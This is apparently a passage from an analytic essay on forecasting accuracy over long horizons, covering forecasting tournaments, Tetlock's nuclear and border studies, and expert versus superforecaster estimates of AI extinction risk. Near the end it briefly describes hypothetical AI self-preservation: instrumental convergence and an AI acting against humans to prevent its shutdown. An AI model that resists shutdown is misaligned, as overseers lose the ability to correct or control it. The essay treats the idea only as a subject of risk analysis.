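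But reducing noise does not help people who lack a sensible starting point. Change happened on about 19% of the questions that Satopää and colleagues used to compare trained individuals with trained teams. Someone who knew this and answered 19% every time would have scored about 0.15, which is better than the trained individuals' 0.19 and nearly as good as the trained teams' 0.14. Forecasters could not have known the exact rate in advance, but they could have asked how often the status quo usually changes in a few months. Training people to look for similar past cases would probably help less with forecasting AI takeover, because there are none.

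Satopää and colleagues also repeated the analysis for each of the last 60 days before the outcome. Less noise accounted for almost half of the teams' advantage throughout. Teams reduced bias more at longer horizons, while their advantage in information was greater close to the outcome. Sixty days before the outcome, superforecasters had less noise and less bias than trained teams, but not much more information.

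This favours the more hopeful explanation of the table, that teams needed time to talk. If their late advantage had come only from sharing fresh news, most of it should have come from information. But sixty days before the answer is known is still a very short range compared with 74 years.

### Why shared errors survive

*Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues) found that simple averaging improves forecasts almost entirely by reducing noise. How much a group gains from averaging depends on whether its members make the same errors.

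Suppose each of n people makes a forecast whose error has standard deviation s, and the errors of any two people have correlation r. The errors average zero over many questions. To get the variance of the group's average forecast, we add the n individual variances and the n(n − 1) covariances between different people, then divide by n²:

Variance = [ns² + n(n − 1)rs²] / n² = s²(r + (1 − r)/n)

As the group grows, (1 − r)/n shrinks towards zero, but r doesn't change. The first elite teams had 12 members. If the members of a team that size are typically off by 20 percentage points, s is 0.2. If their errors are independent, r is 0, so the variance of their average is 0.04/12, or about 0.0033, and its typical error is the square root of that, about 5.8 points. If r is 0.5, the variance is 0.04 × (0.5 + 0.5/12), or about 0.0217, and the typical error is 14.7 points. Adding a million more people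 with the same correlation would only reduce it to 14.1 points, the same as averaging two independent forecasters.

Discussion can lower s if members correct each other's mistakes, but it can also raise r if they come to rely on the same articles and arguments. Suppose discussion reduces each member's typical error from 20 points to 15 but raises the correlation from 0.2 to 0.6. For a team of 12, the typical error of the average then rises from 10.3 points to 11.9, even though every member has become more accurate.

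These numbers are invented, but the example matters for interpreting the experiment because Mellers, Ungar and colleagues scored members individually. An organisation that wants one number could average the forecasts of people who have never met, and the individual scores don't show whether a team's average would be more accurate. The organisers learned something about overlap when they combined people's answers for the project's official forecasts. When forecasters hold different pieces of good evidence, their average is too cautious, so the organisers pushed it away from 50%, for example from 70% to 90%. This adjustment helped most with people who had worked alone. Ordinary teams needed less adjustment and superforecaster teams needed none, which Mellers, McCoy and colleagues attribute to how widely the members of those teams had shared what they knew.

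Sharing good evidence makes forecasts more alike, but not necessarily their errors. The greater danger is a mistake that everyone already makes before the discussion. The estimates of Satopää and colleagues imply that trained people working alone gave change an average probability of about 36%, when it happened about 19% of the time. They shared this bias even though they had never discussed the questions with each other, and averaging their forecasts would have removed none of the excess, however many people were included. Members of trained teams gave change an average probability of about 32%, so teamwork removed only about a quarter of the excess.

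Twelve people who forecast AI takeover after reading the same few reports could easily have errors with a correlation of 0.5 or more. They could take close agreement as a sign of accuracy, even though a shared error would also make them agree. Superforecasters largely avoided the bias towards change: their forecasts of change averaged about 21% on questions where change happened about 20% of the time. But the organisers had picked them for their scores on similar questions, and nobody could select forecasters that way for AI takeover.

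A single outcome wouldn't reveal a shared error either. In the first season, forecasters estimated the chance of a lethal confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea by the end of 2011. The best forecasters started at about 20%, the usual rate for a period of that length, and lowered their forecasts as time passed. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman killed a South Korean coast guard officer. Trained teams scored 1.44 on the scale from 0 to 2, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone. Steady forecasts of about 15% and 19% would have earned the same scores. The teams may have been complacent, or they may have been right about the risk and unlucky.

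### What the best teams did

Superforecasters scored 0.25 in the first week of a question, about as well as people working alone did in the last week. Since they were good forecasters to begin with, this doesn't show that putting them in teams improved their accuracy. They also worked much harder, making 7.8 forecasts per question in Year 2 compared with 1.6 for ordinary team members.

Horowitz and colleagues separated the effect of teamwork from the effect of selecting better forecasters by comparing people just above and just below the cutoff for an elite team. Their first-year scores were so close that luck largely decided who was invited. Those invited scored about 0.27 standard deviations better in the second year than similar people who weren't. The researchers included invitees who declined, so that the result would not be distorted by keener people accepting more often.

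Invited forecasters gained skilled teammates, but also the status of having been chosen, which may have motivated them to work harder. The comparison can't separate these two effects, and it covers people who were already near the top. Across the second and third seasons, Horowitz and colleagues found that ordinary teams were only slightly more accurate than individuals on average.

The researchers then studied the comments that team members wrote to explain their forecasts. Members of elite teams wrote longer comments and were more likely to keep commenting after their first one. They also shared the commenting more evenly. The most active member of an elite team typically wrote three to six times as many comments on a question as the average member, while in other teams the ratio was eight or more on about half of the questions. Teams did better when a larger share of their members commented,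 even after the researchers controlled for training and elite status, but the benefit levelled off at about 40% of the team.

The researchers analyzed forecasters' comments with a topic model, a program that groups words that tend to appear together. One group was about teamwork, such as following or thanking a teammate, and two were about analysis, specifically sharing information and reasoning about probabilities. Neither mentioning teammates nor including a lot of analysis was linked to more accurate forecasts on its own. In elite teams, forecasts were more accurate when the comment combined the two, for instance when someone checked a teammate's reasoning and added a calculation. The evidence was weaker for probabilistic reasoning than for sharing information, and the researchers found no such pattern in ordinary teams.

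Like time spent and updating, these habits may only be signs of keen and able people, so a team might not improve by copying them. But the findings fit the formula for shared errors. If one person writes most of the comments, the other members are likely to pick up that person's mistakes. A team that hears from many people who have done their own research has more chances to notice such mistakes.

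Teams in the tournament could also settle disagreements in an unusual way, by checking members' past accuracy. Members mostly used pseudonyms and had no appointed leader, but they could see each other's scores on every closed question. They could therefore give more weight to people who had been right before, whatever their job or confidence. A team forecasting AI takeover would have no relevant scores to check, so its members might defer to whoever had the best credentials or argued most forcefully. The teams that later debated AI risk in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament also largely lacked such scores.

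## Political and technological forecasts checked after years or decades

More effort can improve a forecast only if the outcome is at least partly predictable from the evidence available at the time. The Good Judgment Project's volunteers could predict some outcomes a few months ahead. To test whether anyone can do so decades ahead, researchers need old forecasts that included probabilities and were clear enough to score today, but few people made such forecasts.

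### Experts and simple rules over five years

In an earlier project, reported in 2005, Tetlock collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts on subjects such as economic growth and the risk of war (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, *Forecasting Tournaments*, 2014). Many questions offered three answers, for example whether a country's growth would speed up, slow down or stay about the same.

The average expert did slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than simple rules that predicted more of the same, according to Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*. More sophisticated statistical models beat the experts by a much wider margin than the simple rules did, as Collins notes in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*. Experts who applied one big idea to everything did worse than those who drew on many smaller ones, and their longer-range forecasts were less accurate than random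 guessing.

In a review for Open Philanthropy, *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) found that the experts' accuracy in this project declined less at longer range than he had expected. People often cite the project as evidence that expert accuracy falls to chance within about five years. The experts' forecasts accounted for about 16% of the variation in outcomes one or two years ahead, and about 13% at the longer range, which was usually three to five years. The typical gap between their probabilities and how often events happened grew only from about 15 to 16 percentage points. The experts were already poor at short range, so their accuracy had little room to fall. At the longer range, non-experts did about as well as the experts.

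Tetlock promised the experts anonymity and ran no competition, so they may not have tried as hard as the Good Judgment Project's volunteers.

### Nuclear weapons and borders over 25 years

Tetlock had also asked a few people for forecasts up to 25 years ahead, and the last of these came due in 2022. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) scored them in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*.

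In 1988, 13 people forecast whether each of 21 countries or groups would officially declare that it had nuclear weapons and back this up with a test. In 1997, 34 people answered the same question for a similar list, along with 40 questions about whether countries would break apart or their borders would move. The researchers counted four people in 1988 and 11 in 1997 as experts on nuclear proliferation, and nine in 1997 as experts on borders. The others were highly educated generalists. Everyone gave probabilities for the next 5, 10 and 25 years, in steps of ten percentage points.

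The researchers chose slow changes with known warning signs so that the forecasters would have a fair chance. They also left out countries that nobody suspected of seeking nuclear weapons, such as Iceland.

The table gives Brier scores on a scale from 0 to 1, with two simple rules for comparison. One rule always predicts no change. The other uses the true rate of change for that period as the probability of change in every case, though nobody could have known that rate in advance.

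| Question and horizon | Share that changed | No-change rule | True-rate rule | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 12% | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
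| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The proliferation experts did better than the non-experts. Over 25 years, they gave an average probability of 72% to the cases where a country went nuclear and 9% to the rest, while the non-experts gave 52% and 13%. The border experts had no such advantage. They gave 37% to the border changes that happened within 25 years, slightly less than the non-experts' 41%, and both groups gave 14% to the changes that didn't happen.

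Scores get worse at longer horizons partly because the questions get harder as more things change. Comparing the forecasters with the true-rate rule allows for this. At 25 years, the proliferation experts' score was about half the rule's, and the non-experts' was about a fifth lower. On borders, both groups beat the rule by about a third at 5 and 10 years but only by about a tenth at 25. These fractions are rough because the scores are rounded.

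*Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2023), the researchers' reply to three commentators, also scores forecasters on how well they ordered the cases. The score is roughly the chance that a case of change got a higher forecast than a case of no change, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. On proliferation, the experts' score fell only from 0.98 at 5 years to 0.97 at 25, and the non-experts' from 0.93 to 0.89. On borders, both groups' scores fell from 0.86 to 0.75 over the same range, still well above guessing.

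### How much a few countries can prove

Some skill at 25 years therefore seems real, but the evidence that experts forecast better than non-experts is weaker than it looks. The main test compares the two groups on 126 combinations of country, starting year and horizon. A country went nuclear in only ten of these, and three countries account for all ten: Pakistan for five, North Korea for three and India for two. A group of experts who shared one correct hunch about South Asia and North Korea would have appeared highly skilled.

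One forecaster wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were about to declare themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was 5 to 10 years away. India and Pakistan tested weapons the next year, and North Korea did so in 2006. The pattern of forecasts suggests that this view was common among the experts, who had reasons for it, and rare among everyone else.

The researchers also checked whether the result would have held if Iran, a near miss, had built a bomb. The experts' lead over the non-experts would have grown slightly, because they had given Iran an average chance of 52% over 25 years, compared with the non-experts' 46%. If Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya had followed, the lead would have shrunk but not disappeared.

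Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that they favored the forecasters by asking easy questions about a calm period. Their results refute the claim that nobody can forecast politics decades ahead, but they can't show how many other subjects are predictable over that span.

### Why expertise helped on only one subject

The commentator Daniel Treisman suggests that expertise helps when causes are regular enough for specialists to learn but not so obvious that everyone knows them. The technical steps for building a nuclear bomb are well understood, and governments have fairly few reasons for or against taking them. Borders change for many different local reasons, and someone who knows Sudan well may know little about Ukraine. Poast adds in *Prediction in international relations is hard, sometimes* that non-experts who follow the news will miss technical details and underestimate how hard it is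 to develop a nuclear weapon.

Another commentator, Etel Solingen, thinks the generalists relied too much on the theory that threatened states will arm themselves if they can. The forecasts partly fit this. The generalists gave Saudi Arabia a 14% chance of going nuclear and Japan 10%, compared with the experts' 6% and 5%. But they also gave too low a probability to the countries that did go nuclear, so they were worse than the experts at distinguishing those countries from the ones that didn't.

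Tetlock and colleagues suspect that the experts used a simple method. Most of the experts' forecasts might follow from the answers to a few questions: whether a country has an active weapons programme, whether it fears for its survival, whether allies could reassure it, and whether sanctions or aid could change its plans.

Forecasters of AI takeover would struggle to write a list like this. By 1988 experts could study countries that had built nuclear weapons and others, such as Sweden, that had started weapons programs and abandoned them, but nobody has seen an AI takeover succeed or fail. Some inputs to AI progress, such as the computing power developers use, may follow trends steady enough for specialists to learn. But whether those trends lead to a loss of human control depends on how companies, governments and AI systems will behave, which makes that question look more like the border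 questions.

Proliferation experts also handled the arithmetic of risk better. If an event has a constant chance f in each period, its chance of happening at least once in T periods is:

P = 1 − (1 − f)^T

An event with a constant 10% chance every five years has a 19% chance of happening within 10 years and a 41% chance within 25. Most people who gave at least 10% for the first five years raised their later forecasts by less than a constant risk implies, though the proliferation experts came closest to it. A few more minutes of thought could correct this sort of mistake at any horizon if the risk is constant, but with AI it almost certainly isn't, because the systems keep getting more capable.

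### Forecasts of nuclear war

In 1997 the researchers also asked for the probability that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. That question resembles the takeover question more closely, because it concerns a catastrophe that forecasters have not seen under modern conditions.

| Horizon | Proliferation experts | Others |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 13% |
| 25 years | 11% | 18% |
| 50 years | 29% | 30% |
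| 100 years | 40% | 42% |

There was no nuclear war by 2022, so the experts scored better, averaging 0.01 over the first two horizons compared with 0.06 for the others. Had one broken out before 2007, both groups would have scored badly, and the experts (0.85) would have done worse than the others (0.73). A single outcome decides which group appears more skilful, and people who give low probabilities to a catastrophe will nearly always appear more skilful as long as it hasn't happened.

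The researchers had hoped to use people's records on the earlier questions to decide whose forecasts for 2047 and 2097 to trust. But the two groups' forecasts were almost the same by the 50-year horizon, so knowing which group had done better made no difference.

### Old technology forecasts

Muehlhauser looked for systematic scorings of technology forecasts made at least ten years ahead and concluded that it was difficult to learn much from them, though technology forecasts might seem a better guide to AI than political ones and people have been making them for much longer.

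Some old forecasts are clear enough to check. A 1972 forecast was that atmospheric carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000, and the actual figure was about 370. A 1964 forecast that automation would advance by 2000 from "many menial robot services to sophisticated, high-IQ machines" is harder to judge. Muehlhauser asks how many services count as many, and whether a machine that passed IQ tests but could do nothing else would qualify. A chess program that could beat the world champion existed by 1997, so a judge could call the forecast correct or badly wrong, depending on how strictly they read it.

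Old forecasts also rarely came with probabilities, so nobody can check their calibration. Without a simple forecasting rule to compare them with, it's hard to tell whether the forecasts that came true were difficult. For example, a 1990 forecast that the world would have more people in 2000 would have been correct but easy to make.

Muehlhauser commissioned a new study of several hundred forecasts to avoid some of these problems, but it had others. The study treated every forecast as a prediction of when something would first happen. In 1975, for instance, forecasters correctly described the antennas that deep-space communication stations would have in 1985, but the study scored this forecast as 13 years off because the antennas had been in place since 1972. Muehlhauser advises against drawing major conclusions from the results.

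A few other people have scored individual futurists. *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser 2016) discusses Richard Albright's check of 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had called very likely in 1967. Albright found that fewer than half had arrived on time, which is a poor result for innovations called very likely. About 80% of those in computing and communications had arrived on time, which is more encouraging for AI forecasts, but that success owed a lot to the steadily falling cost of computation.

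*The track record of futurists seems … fine* (Karnofsky, 2022) examined predictions by the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein and reached a fairly hopeful verdict. All three were famous, Clarke particularly for his foresight, so they may not represent everyone who was making predictions at the time. If a thousand people each guess the results of ten coin tosses, one of them will probably get all ten right, and later readers who have heard only of that person will think coin tosses are predictable. People also remember striking failures, which is why a sceptic and an optimist can each produce a long list of examples.

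Conditional forecasts are also hard to score. Poast gives the example of John Mearsheimer, who predicted in 1990 that Europe would return to instability and war if NATO dissolved. Many people count this as a failed forecast because Western and Central European powers did not go back to fighting each other, but Poast thinks it was quite accurate because NATO survived. It seems more reasonable to say that the forecast can't be scored, since its condition was never met. Many AI forecasts are also conditional, because they assume that governments don't intervene or that progress continues at its current pace.

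### Accuracy and horizon on forecasting sites

The websites Metaculus and PredictionBook have large public records of precise forecasts with probabilities, made up to about ten years ahead. niplav's *Range and Forecasting Accuracy* analysed around 45,000 forecasts from each site, using the community's combined forecasts for Metaculus. The correlation between the Brier score and the time left until the question resolved was 0.02 on Metaculus and −0.02 on PredictionBook. Taken at face value, this means people forecast years ahead about as accurately as they forecast days ahead.

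niplav then compared whole questions, and found that those with longer horizons got forecasts that were, if anything, very slightly more accurate. The expected pattern appeared only when niplav compared forecasts on the same question. On both sites, forecasts made closer to the resolution were generally more accurate.

The likely reason is that people ask different kinds of questions at different ranges. A question that resolves in a month may be about a close vote, while a five-year question may be about a dramatic change that probably won't happen. Suppose forecasters give the winning side of the vote 50% a month ahead and 60% the day before. Their Brier scores, on the scale from 0 to 1, are 0.25 and 0.16. They give the dramatic change 20% five years ahead and 10% one year ahead, and it doesn't happen, so they score 0.04 and 0.01. The forecasters improved on both questions as time passed,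 but their five-year forecast still scored better than the one they made the day before the vote. Pooling the four forecasts would therefore make forecasters look more accurate at longer ranges.

Comparing forecasts on the same question removes this problem, but scores still tend to improve as the deadline approaches, which also helped the Good Judgment Project's volunteers. One commenter in *How feasible is long range forecasting*, a LessWrong discussion of Muehlhauser's review, illustrates this with a forecaster who knows that a region has a 10% chance of a large earthquake each year. With a year to go, the right forecast is 10% and the expected score is 0.09 (lower is better). With a month to go and no earthquake so far, the right forecast is 0.9% and the expected score is about 0.009. The score has improved tenfold although the forecaster knows no more about earthquakes.

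In a Good Judgment Project chart that Open Philanthropy published with Muehlhauser's review, ordinary forecasters did about as well as chance 375 days before a question closed and were almost always on the right side of 50% by the end. Some of that improvement must have come from deadlines getting closer. Superforecasters were about as accurate at 375 days as at 125, and Muehlhauser thinks this is compatible with a fairly slow decline in accuracy at longer ranges. But few of the project's questions stayed open for a year, and those that did may have been unusual. Another LessWrong commenter argues that the slope of such a chart mostly reflects which questions the organisers asked. For instance, accuracy would be high at any range for questions about whether the sun will still exist, but low at any range for coin tosses.

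niplav also tried to estimate the range at which forecasts become no better than guessing. The answers ran from less than a day to about 10²¹ years, depending on the site, the comparison and the type of curve, so the data can't settle this.

Tetlock and colleagues had a better design for this purpose, because they asked the same people about the same countries at three horizons. They extrapolated from the scores and projected that after a little over 50 years, border forecasts would be no better than saying 50% every time, while proliferation forecasts would still be better than that after 100. But scores at three horizons are weak evidence about a longer one, and 50% is a very low standard for rare events. Always predicting no change would have beaten it in every row of their results.

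### No measurements of effort

None of these studies measured whether people who put more effort into a long-range forecast made a better one. This is the main gap in the evidence on deliberation. The Good Judgment Project recorded effort but asked short-range questions, and the researchers who scored long-range forecasts had no useful record of effort.

Tetlock's forecasters all worked quickly, spending about a minute on each country, and were instructed to give "rapid-fire, best educated guesses". For the study he commissioned, Muehlhauser looked for documents whose authors seemed to have worked hard, so the study had no careless forecasts for comparison. niplav's data include when people made their forecasts but not how long they thought about them.

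The closest substitute for a direct test of deliberation is comparing experts with non-experts, since experts have already done years of reading. On nuclear proliferation, experts forecast more accurately than generalists for the same time spent, even 25 years ahead. A generalist who spent a week learning what the experts knew might have closed much of the gap, especially if a handful of questions captures most of that knowledge. Tetlock and colleagues propose testing a similar idea in a tournament running from 2024 to 2049, by giving non-experts a checklist. On border changes, experts with years of study did no better than well-informed generalists, so it's hard to see why another ten hours would have helped.

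Averaging several people's forecasts helped most at 25 years. At that range, a simple average also did slightly better than a more complex method designed to combine different people's information, though the complex method did better at 5 and 10 years. The researchers think this is because disagreements about the distant future were largely noise. If so, asking more people may be a better use of effort than asking one person to think for longer, though averaging wouldn't remove any error they all shared.

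An experiment that randomly assigned forecasters different amounts of thinking time would settle whether more deliberation improves long-range forecasts, but one started now with 25-year questions would not produce results until 2051.

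## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helps to run, held a long-range forecasting tournament. Participants estimated the chance that AI, nuclear war and other dangers would wipe out humanity by 2100, argued about their estimates for months, and then forecast again.

The designers knew the lack of feedback would be a problem. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) called forecasting tournaments "misaligned with the goal of producing actionable forecasts of existential risk". They also thought it hard to find short-range questions that could stand in for long-range ones.

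### Participants, stages and prizes

The tournament ran from June through October 2022 with 169 people, of whom 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts. Some of the organisers' posts swap these two numbers, including Hadshar's post on the AI results. But the table in that post includes forecasts from 88 superforecasters, which is impossible if only 80 took part. Williams reports in a post on biological risks for the same institute that 89 superforecasters completed the opening survey.

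The superforecasters had earned that label in the Good Judgment Project or done very well in similar later tournaments. The experts worked on AI, nuclear weapons, biology, climate change or existential risk in general, and about 30 specialised in AI. The organisers recruited the experts partly through groups that work on existential risk, so these experts were probably more worried about it than a typical expert. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and concern about AI is common in that movement.

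The superforecasters were not a random sample either. Ezra Karger, an economist who helped run the tournament, recalled three superforecasters who turned him down because they didn't think the risks were serious (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*).

Participants first made their forecasts independently. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and could revise their forecasts. Next, the organisers merged each team of superforecasters with a team of experts for more debate and another revision. Finally, the teams looked at each other's forecasts and could update once more. Each team also wrote a shared page setting out the best case for its median forecast, the arguments for higher and lower forecasts, and the main disagreements.

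Team members voted on whose comments and explanations had been most useful, and the winners received cash prizes. The organisers also set money aside for bonuses in 2024 and 2030, to reward accuracy on questions that would resolve by then. But it is hard to motivate anyone with a small payment in 2100, so on the long-range questions the organisers paid people for correctly predicting what other participants would say (reciprocal scoring). The headline risk estimates are people's own beliefs, which they gave separately and without a reward for accuracy.

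According to Matt Clancy's *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament and together wrote more than five million words, or about 30,000 each. But there were 59 questions, and everyone had to answer the ones about existential risk and a random selection of the other 45. Someone who spent 50 hours and answered 25 questions would have had two hours for each, including time spent reading other people's comments. Participants may therefore have thought less about AI extinction than four months of debate would suggest.

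### Forecasts of AI catastrophe and extinction

The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as the human population falling below 5,000. Neither question would count an AI takeover that left most people alive. The table gives the final median forecasts that Hadshar reports for catastrophe or extinction caused by AI.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts | Experts' median divided by superforecasters' |
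|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% | 35 |
| Catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% | 7 |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | 6 |
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 200 |
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 37 |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |

Forecasts within each group varied widely around these medians. According to a reply under *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, another of the institute's posts, one superforecaster initially gave a 21.9% chance of AI-caused extinction by 2030, more than 200,000 times the superforecasters' final median.

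Both groups put the chance of extinction from natural causes, such as an asteroid, at about 0.004%. Karger points out that scientists have long records of asteroid impacts to work from. There is no usable base rate for AI, and the experts' estimate of that risk was about eight times the other group's.

The experts and superforecasters disagreed less about AI's abilities than about its dangers. The experts' median date for an advanced AI system, defined by a long list of abilities, was 2046, and the superforecasters' was 2060. But the experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in at least one year before 2100, while the superforecasters gave 2 to 3%. Many superforecasters seem to have expected that AI would become very capable, but that society would adopt it slowly and keep it under control.

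### How far the debate moved them

Before any discussion, the superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.5%, and the AI experts' was 6%. By the end, the medians were 0.38% and 3%. The gap narrowed from 5.5 to 2.6 percentage points, but the experts' median was still about 8 times the superforecasters', down from 12 times.

All of this convergence came from the experts. The superforecasters in effect gave the experts' opinion no weight, moving slightly further from the experts' starting point despite months of hearing from people who thought the risk was much higher. If they had given the experts' initial 6% a weight of 10% and their own 0.5% a weight of 90%, they would have ended up at about 1.05%.

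The debate may not have caused the experts' forecasts to change. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that news during the tournament might have made experts less worried by showing that more people were taking AI safety seriously. The tournament had no comparison group that made the same forecasts without the debate. About 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and a median can change when people leave even if nobody changes their mind. Karger considers the dropout rate a big problem for measuring changes in belief, though he thinks those who left mostly wouldn't have changed their forecasts much.

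The change in the experts' forecasts was statistically significant only if people forecast independently, which is doubtful after months of discussion in teams. The Unjournal, which publishes evaluations of research, released two reviews of the tournament report in 2024, including *Evaluation 1 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. The reviewers wanted more statistical measures and more formal inference. The later journal article did not adopt this and other major suggestions, according to a comparison of the versions that The Unjournal asked the AI model Claude to make. The criticism matters most for the experts' shift from 6% to 3%, since only about 30 AI experts gave final forecasts.

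Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants. More of the same effort therefore might not have produced agreement. Even if participants had agreed, they could still have been wrong, and nobody knows whether the experts' lower estimate is closer to the truth.

The disagreement may also matter less for decisions than its size suggests. Hadshar reports that when the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce existential risks, both groups gave the largest share to AI.

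### Receding feedback

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that this stubbornness would be puzzling if the participants were Bayesian agents, who weigh new evidence and revise their probabilities accordingly. They find it less puzzling if the participants had limited time and attention and looked for evidence that confirmed what they already believed.

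On their account, forecasters seek confirmation more as the risk of embarrassing feedback falls. Someone who expects a score next year has a reason to look for mistakes, but someone working on a question about 2100 can read whatever supports their first answer, so extra hours would only produce more arguments for the same number.

Karger and colleagues found that people who were strongly worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts on long-range questions but not on short-range ones. These people also overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk would be.

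The explanation predicts the contrast between long-range and short-range forecasts, but the questions also differed in subject. In the interview, Karger said that the third of participants most worried about AI and the third least worried had similar median forecasts on short-range questions. One of those questions was how much developers would spend on the largest AI training run by 2024. Whether or not they expected to be scored, two people could easily agree about that and still disagree about whether AI will kill everyone.

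The tournament asked about extinction at three horizons, so forecasts can be compared across horizons on the same subject. The gap between experts and superforecasters was larger for 2100 than for 2030 in percentage points, as the explanation would suggest, but much smaller in relative terms. However, the 2030 question is a poor test, because forecasts of 0.02% and 0.0001% will both earn almost perfect scores if humanity survives.

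The worried participants may have overestimated other people's forecasts because they were searching for confirmation, or because they spent time with people who shared their worries. The second seems likely for experts recruited through existential-risk organisations. Both findings concern the people who were most worried about AI, so they don't show that the superforecasters, who changed their forecasts even less, were also looking for confirmation.

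It is plausible that forecasters changed their forecasts so little because feedback was far off, but this explanation is largely untested. A better test would give people the same long-range question and tell a random half that a panel would grade their reasoning in a month. If the explanation is right, that half should change their forecasts more.

### Different starting points

The two groups may have started with very different beliefs about how fragile the world is. Participants who gave higher risks for AI also tended to give higher risks for biological threats and nuclear weapons, although the threats are fairly different. Karger suggests such an underlying belief as an explanation, but he also notes that someone who expects AI to make the other dangers worse would answer the same way.

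Bayesian agents with different starting points can share all their evidence and still disagree. Bayes' rule works on odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't:

New odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the event is going to happen than if it isn't. Suppose both groups hear a reassuring argument with a likelihood ratio of one half. The experts should lower their forecast from 6% to about 3.1%, and the superforecasters from 0.5% to about 0.25%. The gap in percentage points nearly halves, but the experts' odds remain almost 13 times the superforecasters'.

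So the participants could have evaluated every argument reasonably and still ended far apart. It is harder to explain in this way why they gave each other's opinions so little weight. A Bayesian would treat a well-informed person's forecast as evidence too, unless that person seemed biased or seemed to know nothing new. Karger described exchanges in which an expert cited the risk estimates in Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* and a superforecaster replied that these were just one philosopher's opinion. The superforecasters may have viewed the experts' own estimates similarly.

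Most of the disagreement about risk would remain even if the two groups agreed on when artificial general intelligence will arrive. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that it would arrive by 2070. They defined it as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or an equally profound transformation. The superforecasters who answered had earlier given a median of 0.225% for AI extinction by 2100, and now gave 1% for human extinction by then. The AI experts went from 2% to 6%. Their estimate was six times the superforecasters' with the assumption, compared with about nine times without it.

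This explanation is more compatible with receding feedback than it first appears. Different starting points could explain why the groups disagreed, and looking for confirmation of those starting points could explain why months of argument barely weakened them.

### Familiar arguments, fatigue and small numbers

People also have no reason to update on arguments they have already heard, and many of the experts had probably heard these before. An employee of the institute, replying to comments on its announcement, said that most of the experts had already formed considered views.

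It is less likely to apply to everyone. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found that only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that advanced AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. If most AI experts don't know the term, some of the superforecasters probably met the idea for the first time during the tournament. The team pages that Hadshar summarises include several arguments of this kind, for instance that an AI system might act against humans to stop them from shutting it down.

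Familiarity with the arguments doesn't explain very well who changed their forecasts either. The experts should have known the arguments best, yet their median forecast halved, while the superforecasters, who presumably had more to learn about AI, hardly changed theirs. But the experts may have been the ones who heard new arguments, such as the superforecasters' objection that an AI system would have little reason to hunt down millions of people in remote places.

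Fatigue affected the tournament. One participant recalled, in a comment on the announcement, that a single pandemic forecast had taken about 90 minutes. Others often took more than a week to give feedback, and by then the participant had forgotten most of the details. Another participant doubted that written comment threads suited such complicated topics and had wanted to arrange calls. Karger read the discussions as they happened and thought some were excellent, while others were like two ten-year-olds arguing about something neither understood.

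Few of the most active participants changed their minds, although they should have moved more than the rest if fatigue were the main reason for the lack of movement. They may also have been the most committed to their views. A smaller follow-up debate, in which participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on AI risk alone, also produced very little convergence.

The tournament's format may have done more harm than participants' tiredness. Each group met separately before meeting the other, so people could settle on shared arguments and become loyal to them. One participant wondered whether strong team identities had made both sides stubborn.

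The numbers themselves are also a problem, because most people have little practice with very small probabilities. The institute asked several hundred members of the public about the same risks. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 2%, between the superforecasters' and the experts' medians. The organisers then showed them examples of rare events with known probabilities, such as death by lightning, and asked again. The new median was one in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower.

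The examples may have corrected a misunderstanding, or people may have copied the small numbers they were shown. In a follow-up survey, the organisers removed the smallest examples, and several people picked the lowest remaining number. Nobody has tried this on the superforecasters or the AI experts, who are probably less easily swayed. But four months of debate changed the experts' median by a factor of two, so the wording of a question would matter far more than the debate did even if it affected them only a thousandth as much as it affected the public.

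### The first 38 results

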